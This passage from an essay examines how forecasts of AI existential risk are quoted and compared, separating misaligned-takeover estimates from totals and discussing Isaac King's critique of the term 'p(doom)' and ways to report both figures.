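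### Is the error too small to matter?

Ord warned that his estimates could be off by a factor of 3, and Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1% to 40%. Using A's 10% in place of a total of 15% is an error of only a factor of 1.5. For a single estimate, the objection that the mistake is small compared with the existing uncertainty is mostly right.

Averaging many estimates cancels some of the individual errors, since forecasters may guess too high or too low, but leaving out a cause always pushes a total down. Suppose each forecaster's error is independent and typically a factor of 3. The typical error in the geometric mean of *n* forecasts is then a factor of 3^(1/√*n*). For eight forecasters that is about 1.5, the same as A's omission, and for a hundred it is about 1.12. If all hundred had left out a third of the risk, their average would still be too low by a factor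 of 1.5. Real forecasters read the same reports and one another's numbers, so their errors cancel less well than this.

The omission also affects comparisons between one forecaster's estimates for two hazards. The forecaster's general pessimism largely cancels out of the ratio, but the ratio would still be distorted if one estimate covered only part of the risk from its hazard and the other covered all of it.

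### Does misalignment make up most of the risk?

If misalignment accounts for nearly all of someone's estimate of total AI risk, their estimate for misaligned takeover alone is a good approximation of the total. Eli Lifland's 30% for misaligned takeover was at least three quarters of his 35% to 40% total, so the approximation is tolerable in his case.

But this depends on what each person believes about the other routes. The median researcher in the 2020 survey attributed only half of AI risk to misalignment. Carlsmith hasn't said what share he would attribute to it, so a reader who treats his 5% as close to his total is assuming that share is nearly 100%.

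The approximation can also get worse over time. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 20% chance and other routes a separate 4%, so takeover makes up 83% of the total. If alignment research then cuts the risk of takeover to 4% and the other risks stay the same, takeover makes up half of the total.

### Are the categories too blurred?

This is the most serious of the three objections. Under Carlsmith's definitions, it is unclear how to classify a coup in which a colonel persuades an AI to help against its makers' wishes. *The Economics of p(doom)* counts voluntarily handing decisions to AI to keep up with competitors as takeover, but Carlsmith's premises would exclude many such cases.

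When some cases could count as either takeover or misuse, a forecaster can give a range for each. Suppose someone gives 8% to clear cases of takeover, 4% to clear cases of misuse and 3% to cases that could be either. Takeover is then 8% to 11% and misuse is 4% to 7%, but the total is 15% wherever the forecaster draws the line. Blurred categories are therefore a good reason to publish the total rather than use the takeover figure in its place.

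Total AI risk is also hard to define precisely, because AI will probably play some part in almost every future war. Forecasters need a rule for when to attribute harm to AI. The tournament's rule had a one-year limit, and other rules would be reasonable too, as long as forecasters say which one they used.

### King's case against "p(doom)"

Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people who want to reduce AI risk should drop the term. He pointed out that it could mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. People who have different events in mind will argue about the wrong things. One may doubt that language models can lead to AGI, while another is talking about how hard it would be to align a superintelligence.

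In one commenter's example, Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably disempower humanity without killing everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob takes her to mean extinction, asks why AI would kill everyone, and gives his own p(doom) as 5%. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, when he actually gives it 95% and accepts it as a consequence of progress. They never get to their real disagreement, which is whether that consequence is acceptable.

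King is right that "p(doom)" is ambiguous, but his list covers only periods and conditions. He mentions that people also disagree about what "doom" means, without separating misaligned AI from misuse. When a commenter asked where risks from sources other than AI belonged, he agreed that he had left out a source of confusion. He wrote that one person might have a high p(doom) because of bioterrorism, and another might assume that the worry was about AI. The worry could be about both if the terrorists used AI.

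Avoiding the term "p(doom)" wouldn't have prevented the confusion over Ord and Carlsmith, because neither of them presented his estimate as a p(doom). Other people dropped the restriction to misaligned AI while using ordinary words like "AI risk". A writer who says "a 5% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070" states the outcome and the period, but still misquotes Carlsmith by leaving out that restriction.

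King also thought that the term "p(doom)" puts people off. He believed that explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, that critics dismiss them as made up, and that the term has become a sign of belonging to a subculture. He called this "complete speculation", based on arguments he had had on Twitter. He may be right about general audiences, for whom he recommended plain phrases such as "it's risky", but a grant-maker or an economist needs a number. He advised people comfortable with probability to describe exactly which future events they mean. This advice is the more useful part of his essay, and people can follow it whether or not they give up the term.

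### Repairs

The simplest fix is to state the scope whenever giving the number. A could say, "I give 10% to misaligned AI permanently disempowering humanity by 2100." This would stop a careful reader from ranking A below B, but it wouldn't show whose estimate of total AI risk is higher.

A could prevent this mistake by publishing both figures, adding: "My total for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 15%, which includes that 10%." Without the words "which includes", a reader might add the figures and get 25%. When Wei Dai asked Carlsmith for an overall figure in 2021, a sentence like this would have answered the question. Publishing both figures would also let a journalist in 2026 compare the new total with the old one, instead of wrongly concluding that A had changed their mind.

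To compare hazards, a reader would need a second figure and also an estimate of how much of the pandemic risk in Ord's table involves AI. The reader could then count that part under AI, under pandemics, or under both, depending on the decision. The estimate would be a rough guess, as is the table's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

People who compile lists of estimates usually have to work with the figures others have given. They can put takeover figures and totals in separate columns, leave a cell empty where someone gave no figure, and average only within a column. Leaving many cells empty is better than filling them by multiplying takeover figures by a typical ratio of total risk to takeover risk.

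Comparing one person's takeover estimate with another's estimate of total AI risk reliably shows who is more worried only when the takeover estimate is larger. Suppose A puts takeover at 15% and B puts total AI risk at 12%, for the same outcome, period and conditions. A's total must be at least 15% and B's takeover estimate can be at most 12%, so A is more worried on both measures. If A had put takeover at 10% instead, either person could have the higher estimate on each measure, and the only way to find out would be to ask them.
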